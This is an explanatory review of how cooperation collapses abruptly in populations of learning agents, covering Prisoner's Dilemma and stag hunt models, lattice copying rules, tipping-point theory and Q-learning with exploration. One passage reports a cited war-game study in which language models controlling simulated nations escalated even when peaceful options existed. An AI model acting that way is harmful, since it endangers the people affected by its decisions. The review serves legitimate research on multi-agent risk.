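# Predicting abrupt shifts between cooperation and conflict in populations of learning agents

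## What counts as an abrupt shift between cooperation and conflict?

Groups of learning agents can cooperate for a long time, but they can also stop cooperating quickly. A somewhat larger reward for cheating, a scarcer resource, a few newcomers or a little more experimentation may take a group from almost universal cooperation to almost none. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists study these shifts, mostly in simulations, and want to know whether they happen at sharp thresholds and how far in advance those thresholds can be located. "Learning" covers several processes in this literature. An agent may copy a successful neighbour, adjust its behaviour through trial and error in response to rewards (reinforcement learning) or, if it is a language model, adapt to what its prompt contains. A population also learns, in a looser sense, when successful strategies spread and others die out.

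Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, simulated two reinforcement learners in a shared environment, which is about the smallest group in which such a shift can happen. In each round, both choose to cooperate or defect. While the environment prospers, each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that agent loses 2 and the defector gains 3. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses in that round. From the collapse onwards, both lose 5 per round whatever they do, and the environment has a 1% chance of recovering each round.

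These agents switch abruptly between defection and cooperation as the discount factor changes. This number, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a learner gives to future rewards. In *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024), it rose slowly from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell again, in steps of 0.005, while the two agents kept learning. The pair stayed close to full defection until about 0.83 and then switched to cooperation. On the way down, they kept cooperating until about 0.71, where they suddenly became defectors again. This is *hysteresis*, meaning cooperation disappears at one value and comes back at another. Between the two values the system is *bistable*, so either outcome can last, depending on where the agents start or on chance.

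A calculation from the rewards shows that both habits can hold at the same discount factor, say 0.75, because each agent does better by matching the other. If both cooperate, an agent that switches to defecting gains about 1.2 at once (after allowing for an immediate collapse) but loses about 1.7 in expected future reward, because a collapse would end a prosperous period that was otherwise safe. If both defect, defecting still brings an agent about 1.3 more at once than cooperating would, but the agent loses only about 0.7 in expected future reward, because the environment will probably collapse before long anyway.

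### The games underneath

Most of this research builds on games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Such a game has four payoffs: the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S). The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
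|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) uses the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The game is therefore a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Cooperating here means giving up some payoff to benefit others, and defecting means refusing to.

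The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Swapping the values of R and T above, so that R = 5 and T = 3, produces a stag hunt. Hunting the stag becomes the best reply to a partner who hunts the stag, while hunting a hare remains the best reply to a partner who hunts a hare.

The difference matters for thresholds, and a *mean-field calculation* shows why. Such a calculation replaces each agent's particular partners by an average over the population. Suppose a share x of a large population cooperates and each agent plays once with a random partner. Cooperating then pays more than defecting by

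(R − T)x − (P − S)(1 − x).

With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers, this comes to −1 − x, which is negative for every x. Agents who drift towards the action with the higher payoff therefore end up defecting from any mixed start, and zero cooperation is the only stable state. With the stag hunt numbers, it comes to 3x − 1, so cooperation spreads if more than a third of agents cooperate and dies out if fewer do. This game has two stable states, each with a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) gives the general rule from evolutionary game theory that stable population states coincide with Nash equilibria, the outcomes from which no player gains by changing only their own action.

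The stag hunt is not strictly a social dilemma, because individual and common interest coincide once everyone expects cooperation. Barfuss classes it as a problem of selecting between equilibria. But a Prisoner's Dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt when players meet repeatedly or their actions have lasting consequences. In the two-agent simulation, every round in the prosperous state is a Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs 3 > 1 > 0 > −2), but the risk of collapse gives the long-run problem the structure of a stag hunt. A tiny difference in starting conditions can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. At a discount factor of 0.75, two runs differed only in one agent's initial probability of cooperating, which was 0.1647584 in one and 0.1647587 in the other. Both looked settled for more than 200 learning steps, but the first ended in full defection and the second in full cooperation.

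### Defection, conflict and miscoordination

"Cooperation broke down" can describe different events. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to act together, from *conflict*, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Its definition of conflict covers any outcome where someone could have gained without anyone else losing, which includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Here, "conflict" means only defection that actively harms others, such as attacking a rival or locking it out of a resource, so overfishing counts as defection but not as conflict.

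A driving experiment in the same report shows miscoordination without a conflict of interest. One language model had learned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, although neither model had anything to gain from blocking the ambulance. The war games of Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues also describe, are at the other extreme. Language models controlled eight simulated nations, and all five models in the study escalated in some form even when peaceful options were available.

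Experiments often measure only one of the three. Agents in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma cannot attack, so a fall in cooperation shows that they stopped helping, but not whether they would attack if they could. Results about shared opinions may not apply to cooperation either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) derives how many stubborn agents it takes to force all the others into one opinion. Such a *committed minority*, which keeps to one behaviour whatever the others do, could also matter for cooperation, but the agents in that model only choose between two opinions and give up nothing to help each other.

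### Thresholds, and four ways to cross one

Experimenters vary a *control parameter*, such as the temptation to defect, the supply of a resource or the density of agents, and measure an *order parameter*, usually the share of agents that cooperate. A *threshold* is the value of the control parameter at which the population's long-run behaviour changes qualitatively. Experimenters usually look for thresholds with a *parameter sweep*, repeating the same run at many values of the control parameter.

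Some papers use looser definitions. *Parametric Open Source Games* defines the "empirical critical coupling" as the first value in the sweep at which cooperation, averaged over 20 starts, crosses 0.5. Any curve that rises from low to high cooperation has such a point, even if the rise is gradual. A threshold in a large population may also be hard to find in a small one. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) varied the ratio of benefit to cost and the spread of learning rates within a population. With 10 agents, repeated runs at the same settings often ended differently. With 1,000 agents, the outcome was nearly certain, and a sharp boundary separated the settings that led to universal defection from those that led to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections.

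In a *continuous transition*, the order parameter changes without a jump as the system crosses a threshold, though it may fall very steeply nearby. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) describes such a transition among agents that copy their neighbours. The control parameter is the sucker's payoff. When it is above zero, the game is a "snowdrift" game, in which cooperating alone is still better than mutual defection. When it is below zero, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the mean-field calculation, the share of cooperators falls continuously to zero as the payoff falls to zero. Universal defection is then an *absorbing state*, which the population cannot leave because no cooperator remains to copy. For other parameter values, the same model has a *discontinuous transition*, in which the share jumps, so the type of transition is not a fixed property of a game.

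Learners that explore can escape from absorbing states. The *exploration rate* is how often a learner tries actions that currently look worse. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) shows that learners with some exploration never reach exactly full cooperation or full defection. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cooperation drops rapidly beyond a critical level of exploration, but calls the transition continuous. Its evidence is an average over 30 runs at each setting, and such an average can change gradually even if every run ends at one extreme or the other.

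For true jumps, the standard classification comes from climate science. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish jumps that follow from a bifurcation, from noise and from the speed of change. One of their equations is enough to show all three:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

In this model, which is not specific to cooperation, x can represent how far a group has strayed from cooperating, and μ and λ can represent outside conditions. As long as μ is positive, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. If x starts below the unstable equilibrium, it returns to the stable one, but if it starts above, it grows without limit.

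As μ shrinks, the two points approach each other, meet when μ is zero and vanish, after which x diverges from every starting value. This is a *fold bifurcation*, also called a saddle-node bifurcation. A stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear, so the system has to move elsewhere, perhaps far away. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports a jump with the outward signs of a fold in a population of reinforcement learners with reputations. As the temptation to defect rises, the population shifts abruptly from full cooperation to full defection, with a bistable region around the jump.

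Even with μ and λ fixed, random disturbances can tip the system by pushing x across the gap of 2√μ between the two points. A few accidental defections in a row could do this to a cooperating group whose basin is small. Chance can also decide which state a system first settles into. In *Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource* (2020), simulated networks with identical settings ended in full cooperation and in full defection about equally often. This demonstrates bistability, but it is a weaker result than a jump out of a settled state.

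In the final case, there is no noise, μ is fixed and λ rises at a steady speed r. The resting point moves and x follows with a lag. If r is larger than μ, x can't keep up and diverges, even though a stable state exists at every moment. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* describes a similar case in which the agents use up a shared resource during the first round of learning, before their behaviour has had time to adjust.

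Slowing the change sometimes fails to prevent an abrupt shift. In models of ecological networks, *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) finds cases where only a rate of practically zero prevents collapse. Slow change can even be more dangerous than fast change. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (2016) models a public goods game, in which players' contributions are multiplied by a factor, here swinging between 1.5 and 7.5, before the players share the proceeds. Fast swings let cooperators and defectors coexist, much as they would at the average of 4.5, but slow swings drive the population extinct because the factor stays for long stretches at low values where coexistence is impossible.

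### Two prediction problems

Someone who plans to deploy a population of learning agents would like to know in advance at which temptation, scarcity or group size cooperation fails. Finding these thresholds means mapping outcomes across parameter space. Barfuss and colleagues did this by brute force for the two-agent environment, with 250 random starts at each of 31 discount factors. This was feasible because their learners are a set of equations that a computer solves quickly.

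An operator whose agents are already running may have no map, or may not know where the system is on it, and wants a warning that a threshold is near. Such a warning might come from *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain thresholds. This slowing should show up in *early-warning signals*, statistics such as variance that are expected to change before the threshold is reached.

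A good map shows where a population is bistable, but not when a chance disturbance will tip it. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) points out that a jump caused purely by noise does not involve approaching a bifurcation, so the usefulness of warning signals for such jumps is disputed. A jump caused by rapidly changing conditions involves no loss of stability either, although variance did rise beforehand in one simple model.

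Interest in both problems has grown with the prospect of many AI agents interacting. Hammond and colleagues list phase transitions among the "destabilising dynamics" of multi-agent systems, along with feedback loops, cycles, chaos and distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training). They define a phase transition as an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour after a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that deployers test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even where each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

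There is more concern about these shifts than evidence for them. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most work so far has studied these dynamics in "small, abstract games with simple AI systems and learning algorithms". The example of two learners in a collapsing environment fits that description. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that larger learning systems behave in similar ways, but they list the conditions under which this happens as an open research question.

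## Where does cooperation break down when agents copy their neighbours?

Researchers know most about thresholds in populations of agents much simpler than these two reinforcement learners. Each agent occupies a point on a grid and either always cooperates or always defects, unless it copies a different strategy from a neighbour. Copying is the only way it learns, and it has no memory and doesn't plan. Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the standard model in 1992. Their agents play a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour and, in the most studied version, also with themselves. After each round, all agents simultaneously adopt the strategy of whoever earned the most among themselves and their neighbours.

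Defectors would win this game if agents were paired at random. On a grid, cooperators can survive by forming compact clusters, because those in the interior meet only other cooperators and so aren't exploited. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) calls this effect network reciprocity.

Whether the clusters last can depend on whether agents update all at once or one at a time. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance reran one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When all agents updated at once, defection spread in an intricate symmetrical pattern and many cooperators survived, but when they updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They argued that updating one at a time is more realistic because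 most real populations have no shared clock. However, cooperators survive in many of the grid models below, where agents also update one at a time.

### From local payoffs to a threshold

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1997), Szabó and Tőke made copying probabilistic and measured where cooperation fails. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b > 1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0, so only b, the temptation to defect, varies. Each agent plays with its four nearest neighbours and with itself, and self-play gives every cooperator one extra point.

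At each step, the simulation picks a random agent X and then a random neighbour of X, called Y. If their total payoffs are E_X and E_Y, then X copies Y's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E_Y − E_X)/K)).

The constant K measures noise. When K is close to zero, X copies Y almost every time Y earns more and almost never when Y earns less. A larger K makes mistakes more common.

A lone defector among cooperators collects b from each of its four neighbours, or 4b in total. Each of those neighbours collects 1 from itself and 1 from each of its three cooperating neighbours, but nothing from the defector, so it earns 4. The defector earns more, and sooner or later a neighbour copies it. Each of the two defectors then has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while the cooperators next to them still earn 4. If b is below 4/3, the defectors now earn less than those cooperators,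 and their number tends to fall.

When b = 1.2 and K = 0.1, a cooperator that compares its payoff of 4 with a lone defector's 4.8 copies the defector with a probability of 99.97%. There are then two defectors, each with a payoff of 3.6. If one of them compares itself with a cooperating neighbour whose payoff is 4, it switches to cooperation with a probability of 98%. Sometimes the original defector is the one that switches, which moves defection by one square. Szabó and Tőke describe small "gangs" of defectors that wander about in this way. Gangs merge when they meet, and occasionally one splits or disappears. A lone defector disappears only if it copies a cooperator with a lower payoff. At b = 1.2, the chance of this at each comparison is 0.03% when K = 0.1 but 17% when K = 0.5.

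Full cooperation is stable if gangs of defectors merge and disappear faster than they split, so the threshold for the whole population can differ from 4/3, the value of b at which the ranking of local payoffs changes. At K = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke found that defectors die out only if b is below 1.2687. Noise probably explains much of the difference. At b = 1.3, a defector in a pair earns only 0.1 less than its cooperating neighbours, so they are almost as likely to copy it as it is to copy them, and a gang can easily grow.

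The break points appear in the results at K = 0.1, where the share of cooperators falls in steps as b rises. It drops sharply near b = 4/3 and near b = 3/2, where a defector with two cooperating neighbours (earning 2b) starts to earn more than a cooperator that earns 3. The steps become sharper as K falls. Cooperation survives each drop, though a coarse parameter sweep could easily suggest that it disappears at one of them.

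Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, studied a rule with no noise and no self-play, under which an agent copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Only the ranking of payoffs matters, and it changes only at a few values of the temptation to defect, b, such as 4/3, 3/2 and 2. They varied the initial share of cooperators and looked for a connected cluster of cooperators large enough to span the grid. Below b = 4/3, such a cluster formed if more than 75.5% of agents cooperated at the start. Between 4/3 and 3/2, a single defector could prevent it, because defection spread across the grid in a net-like pattern that split the cooperators into small groups. Between 3/2 and 2, a spanning cluster could form again, but only if more than 95.5% of agents cooperated at the start. A stronger temptation can thus leave cooperators better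 connected, which a calculation based on average partners would miss.

### How far the threshold moves

Cooperators die out at a second, higher threshold, which Szabó and Tőke put at b = 1.6644 for K = 0.5 and b = 1.8472 for K = 0.1. At K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexist between b = 1.2687 and b = 1.6644, in proportions that do not depend on how the population started.

These precise numbers hold only for this exact model. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) used the same copying rule without self-play. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) reports that the highest threshold on the square grid is then only 1.078. The one extra point that each cooperator gets from self-play therefore accounts for most of the temptation that cooperation could withstand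 in the original model. In a mixed population without self-play, the threshold would be 1. The table compares several versions.

| Model | Noise K | Value of b at which cooperators die out |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, four neighbours, self-play | 0.1 | 1.8472 |
| Square grid, four neighbours, self-play | 0.5 | 1.6644 |
| Square grid, eight neighbours, self-play | 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5 | below 1.4 |
| Square grid, four neighbours, no self-play | about 0.32 (the most favourable) | 1.078 |
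| Kagome lattice, four neighbours, no self-play | close to 0 | 1.5 |

On the square grid without self-play, the temptation threshold peaks at about 1.078 when the noise level K is about 0.32, and falls towards 1 as noise approaches zero or becomes very large. For a temptation slightly below this peak, increasing noise therefore first allows cooperation to survive and then eliminates it. On the Kagome lattice, more noise only lowers the threshold, even though each agent also has four neighbours. The links in this lattice form triangles that share corners, and Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation can survive at very low noise wherever overlapping triangles extend across the whole network.

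### How cooperation fades out

The share of cooperators in Szabó and Tőke's model reaches zero without a jump. Close to the upper threshold b_c, the share c follows a power law,

c ∝ (b_c − b)^β.

Their best fits for the exponent β are 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. Both agree with the value of about 0.58 for *directed percolation*, a class of spreading processes named after fluid seeping through porous material in one direction.

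Because the exponent is below 1, the curve steepens as it approaches the threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold cuts cooperation by about a third (2^(−0.58) ≈ 0.67). A population that has covered seven-eighths of the distance still has about 30% of the cooperation it started with, and it loses all of that in the last eighth. If the decline were a straight line, as simple mean-field calculations usually predict for a continuous transition, only 12.5% would be left at that point. Someone who extrapolates from the earlier, gentler part of the curve will expect cooperation to last longer than it does. A finite grid also makes prediction harder because it blurs the exact point of extinction.

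In directed percolation, an active site can activate its neighbours or become inactive, but no site becomes active on its own. Cooperators in a population that only copies spread in this way, as does an epidemic with no outside source of infection. Grassberger and Janssen conjectured that processes of this type have the same exponents if they have a single absorbing state and no special symmetry. The conjecture appears to cover defectors too, whose gangs die out with an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 as b falls to the lower threshold at K = 0.5.

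Much larger simulations now support the conjecture for social dilemmas. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* reports about 460 million runs of a two-player game and 46 million of a three-player game, each starting from one cooperator on a triangular grid. At the threshold, the chance that any cooperators remained after time t fell as t^(−0.44) in the two-player game and t^(−0.45) in the three-player game. The predicted exponent is −0.45.

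The two games had very different thresholds on the grid. A mean-field calculation puts both at a sucker's payoff of zero, but cooperators on the grid survived only above 0.038 in the two-player game and above 0.262 in the three-player game. The grid therefore made it harder for cooperators to survive in these games, even though clusters can protect them. Knowing that a system belongs to this class helps predict how cooperation will fade near the threshold, but doesn't help locate the threshold. It is also of little use for agents that explore, such as reinforcement learners on a grid, because exploration removes the absorbing state.

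### What turns the decline into a jump

The same paper gives a general condition for a jump. When the share of cooperators x is small, its mean-field equation is approximately

dx/dt = g₁x + g₂x² − g₃x³,

with g₃ positive near the transition. The sign of g₁ determines whether a few isolated cooperators can spread. The sign of g₂ shows whether cooperators make it easier or harder for one another to spread. If g₂ is negative, the share shrinks smoothly to zero as g₁ does. If g₂ is positive, a large group of cooperators can sustain itself even where a few could not. High cooperation then persists after g₁ has turned negative, and when it finally fails, it falls from well above zero.

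In that model, with a temptation of 1.1, g₂ becomes positive once more than one in eleven games involves three players instead of two. With a sucker's payoff of −0.1, cooperation is possible only if at least a third of the games have three players. At that threshold, a cooperative state appears suddenly, with half the population cooperating. If 40% of the games have three players, about 70% of agents cooperate in the long run, but only if roughly 30% did so at the start. Groups of three are not essential, because a second model in the paper has the same mean-field equilibria even though its agents meet only in pairs and keep a short-lived memory of past encounters.

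Punishment can provide this kind of mutual support. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, simulated a public goods game with 1,024 agents in groups of five. Each agent contributes one unit or nothing, and the contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally within the group. A contributor gets back r/5 of its own unit, so without punishment, contributing does not increase an agent's payoff unless r exceeds 5. The population is mixed, not arranged on a grid. Each agent inherits a probability of contributing and a probability of punishing. Successful agents leave more offspring, and mutations occasionally replace a probability with a random number.

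Punishing is costly. In the main simulations, a defector loses 0.8 if all its partners punish, and a punisher loses 0.2 if all its partners defect. Suppose a share x of agents cooperate, and cooperators punish with probability π while defectors never do. The mean-field advantage of cooperating over defecting is then

r/5 − 1 + 0.8πx − 0.2π(1 − x).

This advantage grows with x, because more cooperators means that defectors are fined more and each cooperator spends less on punishing them. If cooperators punish half the time, cooperating earns more than defecting in an almost fully cooperative population when r is above 3, but in a population of defectors only when r is above 5.5. Between these values the population is bistable, meaning that either behaviour can sustain itself once it is common. Without punishment, both thresholds are 5, so there is no bistable range.

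Hintze and Adami then raised r slowly and lowered it again, averaging over 100 runs. Cooperation gave way to defection near r = 4.15 as r fell, but defection lasted well beyond that value as r rose. Punishment therefore protects whichever behaviour is already common, including defection. They also saw hysteresis without punishment, though it was weaker, and the formula does not predict this. Part of the gap between the two switching points may therefore come from a delay in the population's response to the changing r.

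Punishment also allows the threshold to move while r stays fixed. Once almost everyone cooperates, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers and non-punishers do equally well and the share of punishers drifts at random. If that share falls, cooperation needs a higher r to survive. Cooperation in a population near the threshold can then collapse even though its surroundings haven't changed. Tracking only r and the share of cooperators would not explain the collapse.

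On a grid, raising a single parameter can produce both a jump and a continuous transition. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) placed defectors, ordinary cooperators and punishing cooperators on a square grid with r = 3.8, slightly above the 3.74 at which cooperators can survive without punishment. At low fines, punishers died out because ordinary cooperators enjoyed the benefits of punishment without paying for it. Past a certain fine, the ordinary cooperators suddenly disappeared instead. The two types had formed separate clusters that competed with the defectors independently, and only the punishers' clusters could win. As the fine rose further, the remaining defectors declined continuously, with the exponent of directed percolation, and vanished at a fine of about 0.326 (for a punishment cost of 0.1).

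The order can also be reversed. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) describes populations in which cooperation first rises smoothly and then jumps to 100% through a fold bifurcation, so a smooth start to a parameter sweep doesn't rule out a jump later.

### A third strategy

A third strategy can extend the range of cooperation but also produce new kinds of instability. *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) adds tit-for-tat players, who cooperate with cooperators but not with defectors and incur a cost for monitoring their partners. Tit-for-tat players can displace defectors, defectors can displace cooperators, and cooperators can displace tit-for-tat players because they avoid the monitoring cost. On the square grid, this cycle sustained cooperation even at b =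 1.99, provided the monitoring cost was below 0.468.

The same three strategies behaved differently when each agent had four partners chosen at random from the whole population. At high temptations, the population began to oscillate. With a monitoring cost of 0.1, the swings grew gradually as b rose. At much higher costs, the swings were at full size as soon as they appeared, and each strategy in turn took over almost the entire population. Average cooperation over a long run would be a poor order parameter here, because it would hide the periods in which nearly everyone defects.

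Punishers who pay into a permanent fund, whether or not anyone defects, can create a similar cycle. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) reports that varying the fine at r = 2 produced three continuous transitions when punishing cost 0.01. When it cost 0.1, the cyclic state appeared abruptly. A 390 × 390 grid with a random start ended with only punishers, even though the three-strategy cycle could invade that state. At these settings, random starts gave reliable results only on grids more than 1,500 agents wide.

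### Feedback from the environment

The agents' actions may also change the payoffs. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) model an environment that is intact when everyone cooperates and degraded when everyone defects. In the intact environment, mutual cooperation pays 3 and the sucker's payoff is 1, while the temptation payoff T and the mutual defection payoff P vary. In the degraded environment, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, because only cooperation can restore what the agents have lost. For any mixture of cooperators and defectors, the payoffs are a weighted average of those in the two environments.

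In the mean-field equation with P = 2, full cooperation is stable until T reaches 3, where cooperation drops abruptly to 50%. If T then decreases, the half-cooperating state remains stable down to T = 2, so the system has hysteresis. With P = 0, full cooperation also loses stability at T = 3, but cooperation then declines smoothly. The share of cooperators in the more cooperative state is 1/(T − 2), which falls from 100% at T = 3 to 50% at T = 4.

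The jump at P = 2 comes from a *transcritical bifurcation*, not a fold. As T rises, an unstable equilibrium approaches full cooperation, whose basin of attraction shrinks until the two equilibria meet and exchange stability. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium afterwards, but even the smallest disturbance drives the population away from it.

Chen and colleagues also ran the model on a 100 × 100 grid. Cooperation stayed at 100% until T was about 3 and then dropped sharply, to about 18% with P = 0 and 35% with P = 2. They regard this as agreement with the theory. The threshold is where the theory predicts, but for P = 0 the drop is far more abrupt than the smooth decline in the equation. They used only one grid size, so it is hard to tell whether this drop is a true jump or a very steep slope.

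Feedback can have the opposite effect when it is local. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) gave each pair of partners its own environment. Cooperation tends to enrich that environment, which makes defection more attractive, and defection tends to deplete it, which makes cooperation more attractive. In a mixed population, this can lead to bistability between full cooperation and full defection, or to lasting oscillations. When each agent has only a few partners, the bistability can disappear and cooperation can settle at a stable intermediate level. Whether feedback makes a collapse abrupt therefore depends on how many partners each agent has, as well as on the payoffs.

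### Scarcity and conflict

*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) describes a model in which agents fight less as resources run out. Every agent holds either one unit of a resource or none, and all receive new units at the same average rate. An agent that receives a second unit splits into two copies, and random deaths keep the population size constant. Cooperation in this model means never attacking. Defectors create conflict by attacking random agents to steal their unit, but they can attack only while holding a unit themselves, and they may lose it in each attack.

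Whether cooperators survive depends on the rate of attacks divided by the rate of supply. If an attacker has a 50% chance of losing its unit, cooperators survive only when this ratio is above 7.58, so cutting the supply can keep them from dying out. Their share rises continuously from zero as supply falls below the threshold, and at half the threshold supply it is already half of what it would be under extreme scarcity. For other probabilities q of losing the unit, the threshold ratio is close to 1/q³.

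Scarcity helps cooperators here because defectors need a unit of the resource to attack, and when units are rare, few defectors hold one at any given moment. Defectors also rob each other, which leaves even fewer able to attack. However, cooperators never take over completely, and the result depends on something other than the resource, such as space, limiting the population. In earlier models by Requejo and Camacho, the resource also limited the number of agents, and a smaller supply reduced the population without changing the mix of strategies. The agents also inherit their behaviour and cannot change it, so the model does not show how agents that adapt during their lives would respond to shortage.

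There is also evidence for the more familiar expectation that scarcity makes people more spiteful. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) cites experiments in which it did. In the paper's model, the owner of a renewable resource repeatedly negotiates with another player over its use. Agreements deplete the resource, and failed negotiations allow it to recover. If the resource grows slowly, spiteful behaviour dominates while it is depleted. The resulting refusals let the resource recover, and repeated dealings between the players then favour fair behaviour again.

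## Why can learning produce a sudden jump?

Unlike agents that only copy their neighbours, reinforcement learners can bring back a strategy that has died out, because they explore. In most of the grid models, cooperation failed after a change in the payoffs. Among learners that explore, the exploration rate is also a control parameter, so changing it can make cooperation fail even if every payoff stays the same.

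### An equation for trial and error

The standard model of such learners is *smooth Q-learning*, which Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive in a few steps. Each agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of what each action pays. After taking action i and receiving a reward r_i, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward:

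Q_i ← Q_i + α(r_i − Q_i),

where α is the learning rate. The agent then chooses its next action with a *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of action i proportional to exp(Q_i/d). Here d is the exploration rate. When d is close to zero, the agent almost always picks the action with the highest estimate. When d is very large, it picks at random.

With only two actions, the softmax rule ties the odds of cooperating to the difference between the two estimates. If x is the probability of cooperating, then

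ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q_C − Q_D)/d.

Now suppose that agents play many rounds between updates, so that rewards average out, and that each update is small. The estimates then drift smoothly towards the average payoffs. Differentiating the equation above and rescaling time gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(x) − d ln(x/(1 − x))],

where g(x) is the payoff advantage of cooperating over defecting. If all agents are identical, x is also the share of the population that cooperates.

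The first term in the brackets shifts behaviour towards whichever action has the higher payoff. On its own, it gives the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful strategies spread. The second term pulls x towards 50%, and the pull grows as behaviour becomes more one-sided. This term comes from *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is highest when both actions are equally likely. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that smooth Q-learners behave as if they received a bonus of d times the entropy of their own choices.

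Learning comes to rest where the two terms balance, which is where

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)/d)).

Economists call these rest points *quantal response equilibria*. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) credits the idea to McKelvey and Palfrey, who extended the Nash equilibrium to players who make errors. The formula has the same form as Szabó and Tőke's copying rule, with d in place of their noise K, but these agents compare the payoffs of two actions rather than their own payoff with a neighbour's.

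*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) extended this averaging to games in which the environment changes. Such equations assume infinitely many interactions between updates. Learners that update from small samples can also switch between stable states by chance, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in a stag hunt.

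### A stag hunt that loses its cooperators

Take a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 4x on average and a defector earns 3x + 2(1 − x), or x + 2. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 3x − 2. Without exploration, cooperation takes over if it starts above two-thirds and dies out if it starts below. With exploration, the rest points solve

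d ln(x/(1 − x)) = 3x − 2.

For small d there are three solutions. Two are stable, one with high cooperation and one with almost none. The third lies between them and is unstable, so a population above it moves to the cooperative state and one below it to the defecting state.

| Exploration rate d | Cooperative state | Unstable point | Defecting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 69.4% | below 0.001% |
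| 0.2 | 99.3% | 73.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.3 | 93.8% | 81.5% | 0.13% |
| 0.32 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 0.20% |
| 0.33 | none | none | 0.24% |
| 1 | none | none | 20% |

At d ≈ 0.321, the cooperative state and the unstable point meet at x ≈ 0.88 and both vanish, in what is called a fold bifurcation. The only rest point left is the defecting one, so the population falls from 88% cooperation to about 0.2%, and the average payoff drops from 3.4 to 2.0. The level of cooperation gives little warning of this fall. At d = 0.3, more than nine-tenths of the way to the threshold, 94% of agents still cooperate, although the population takes longer to recover from small disturbances as d rises.

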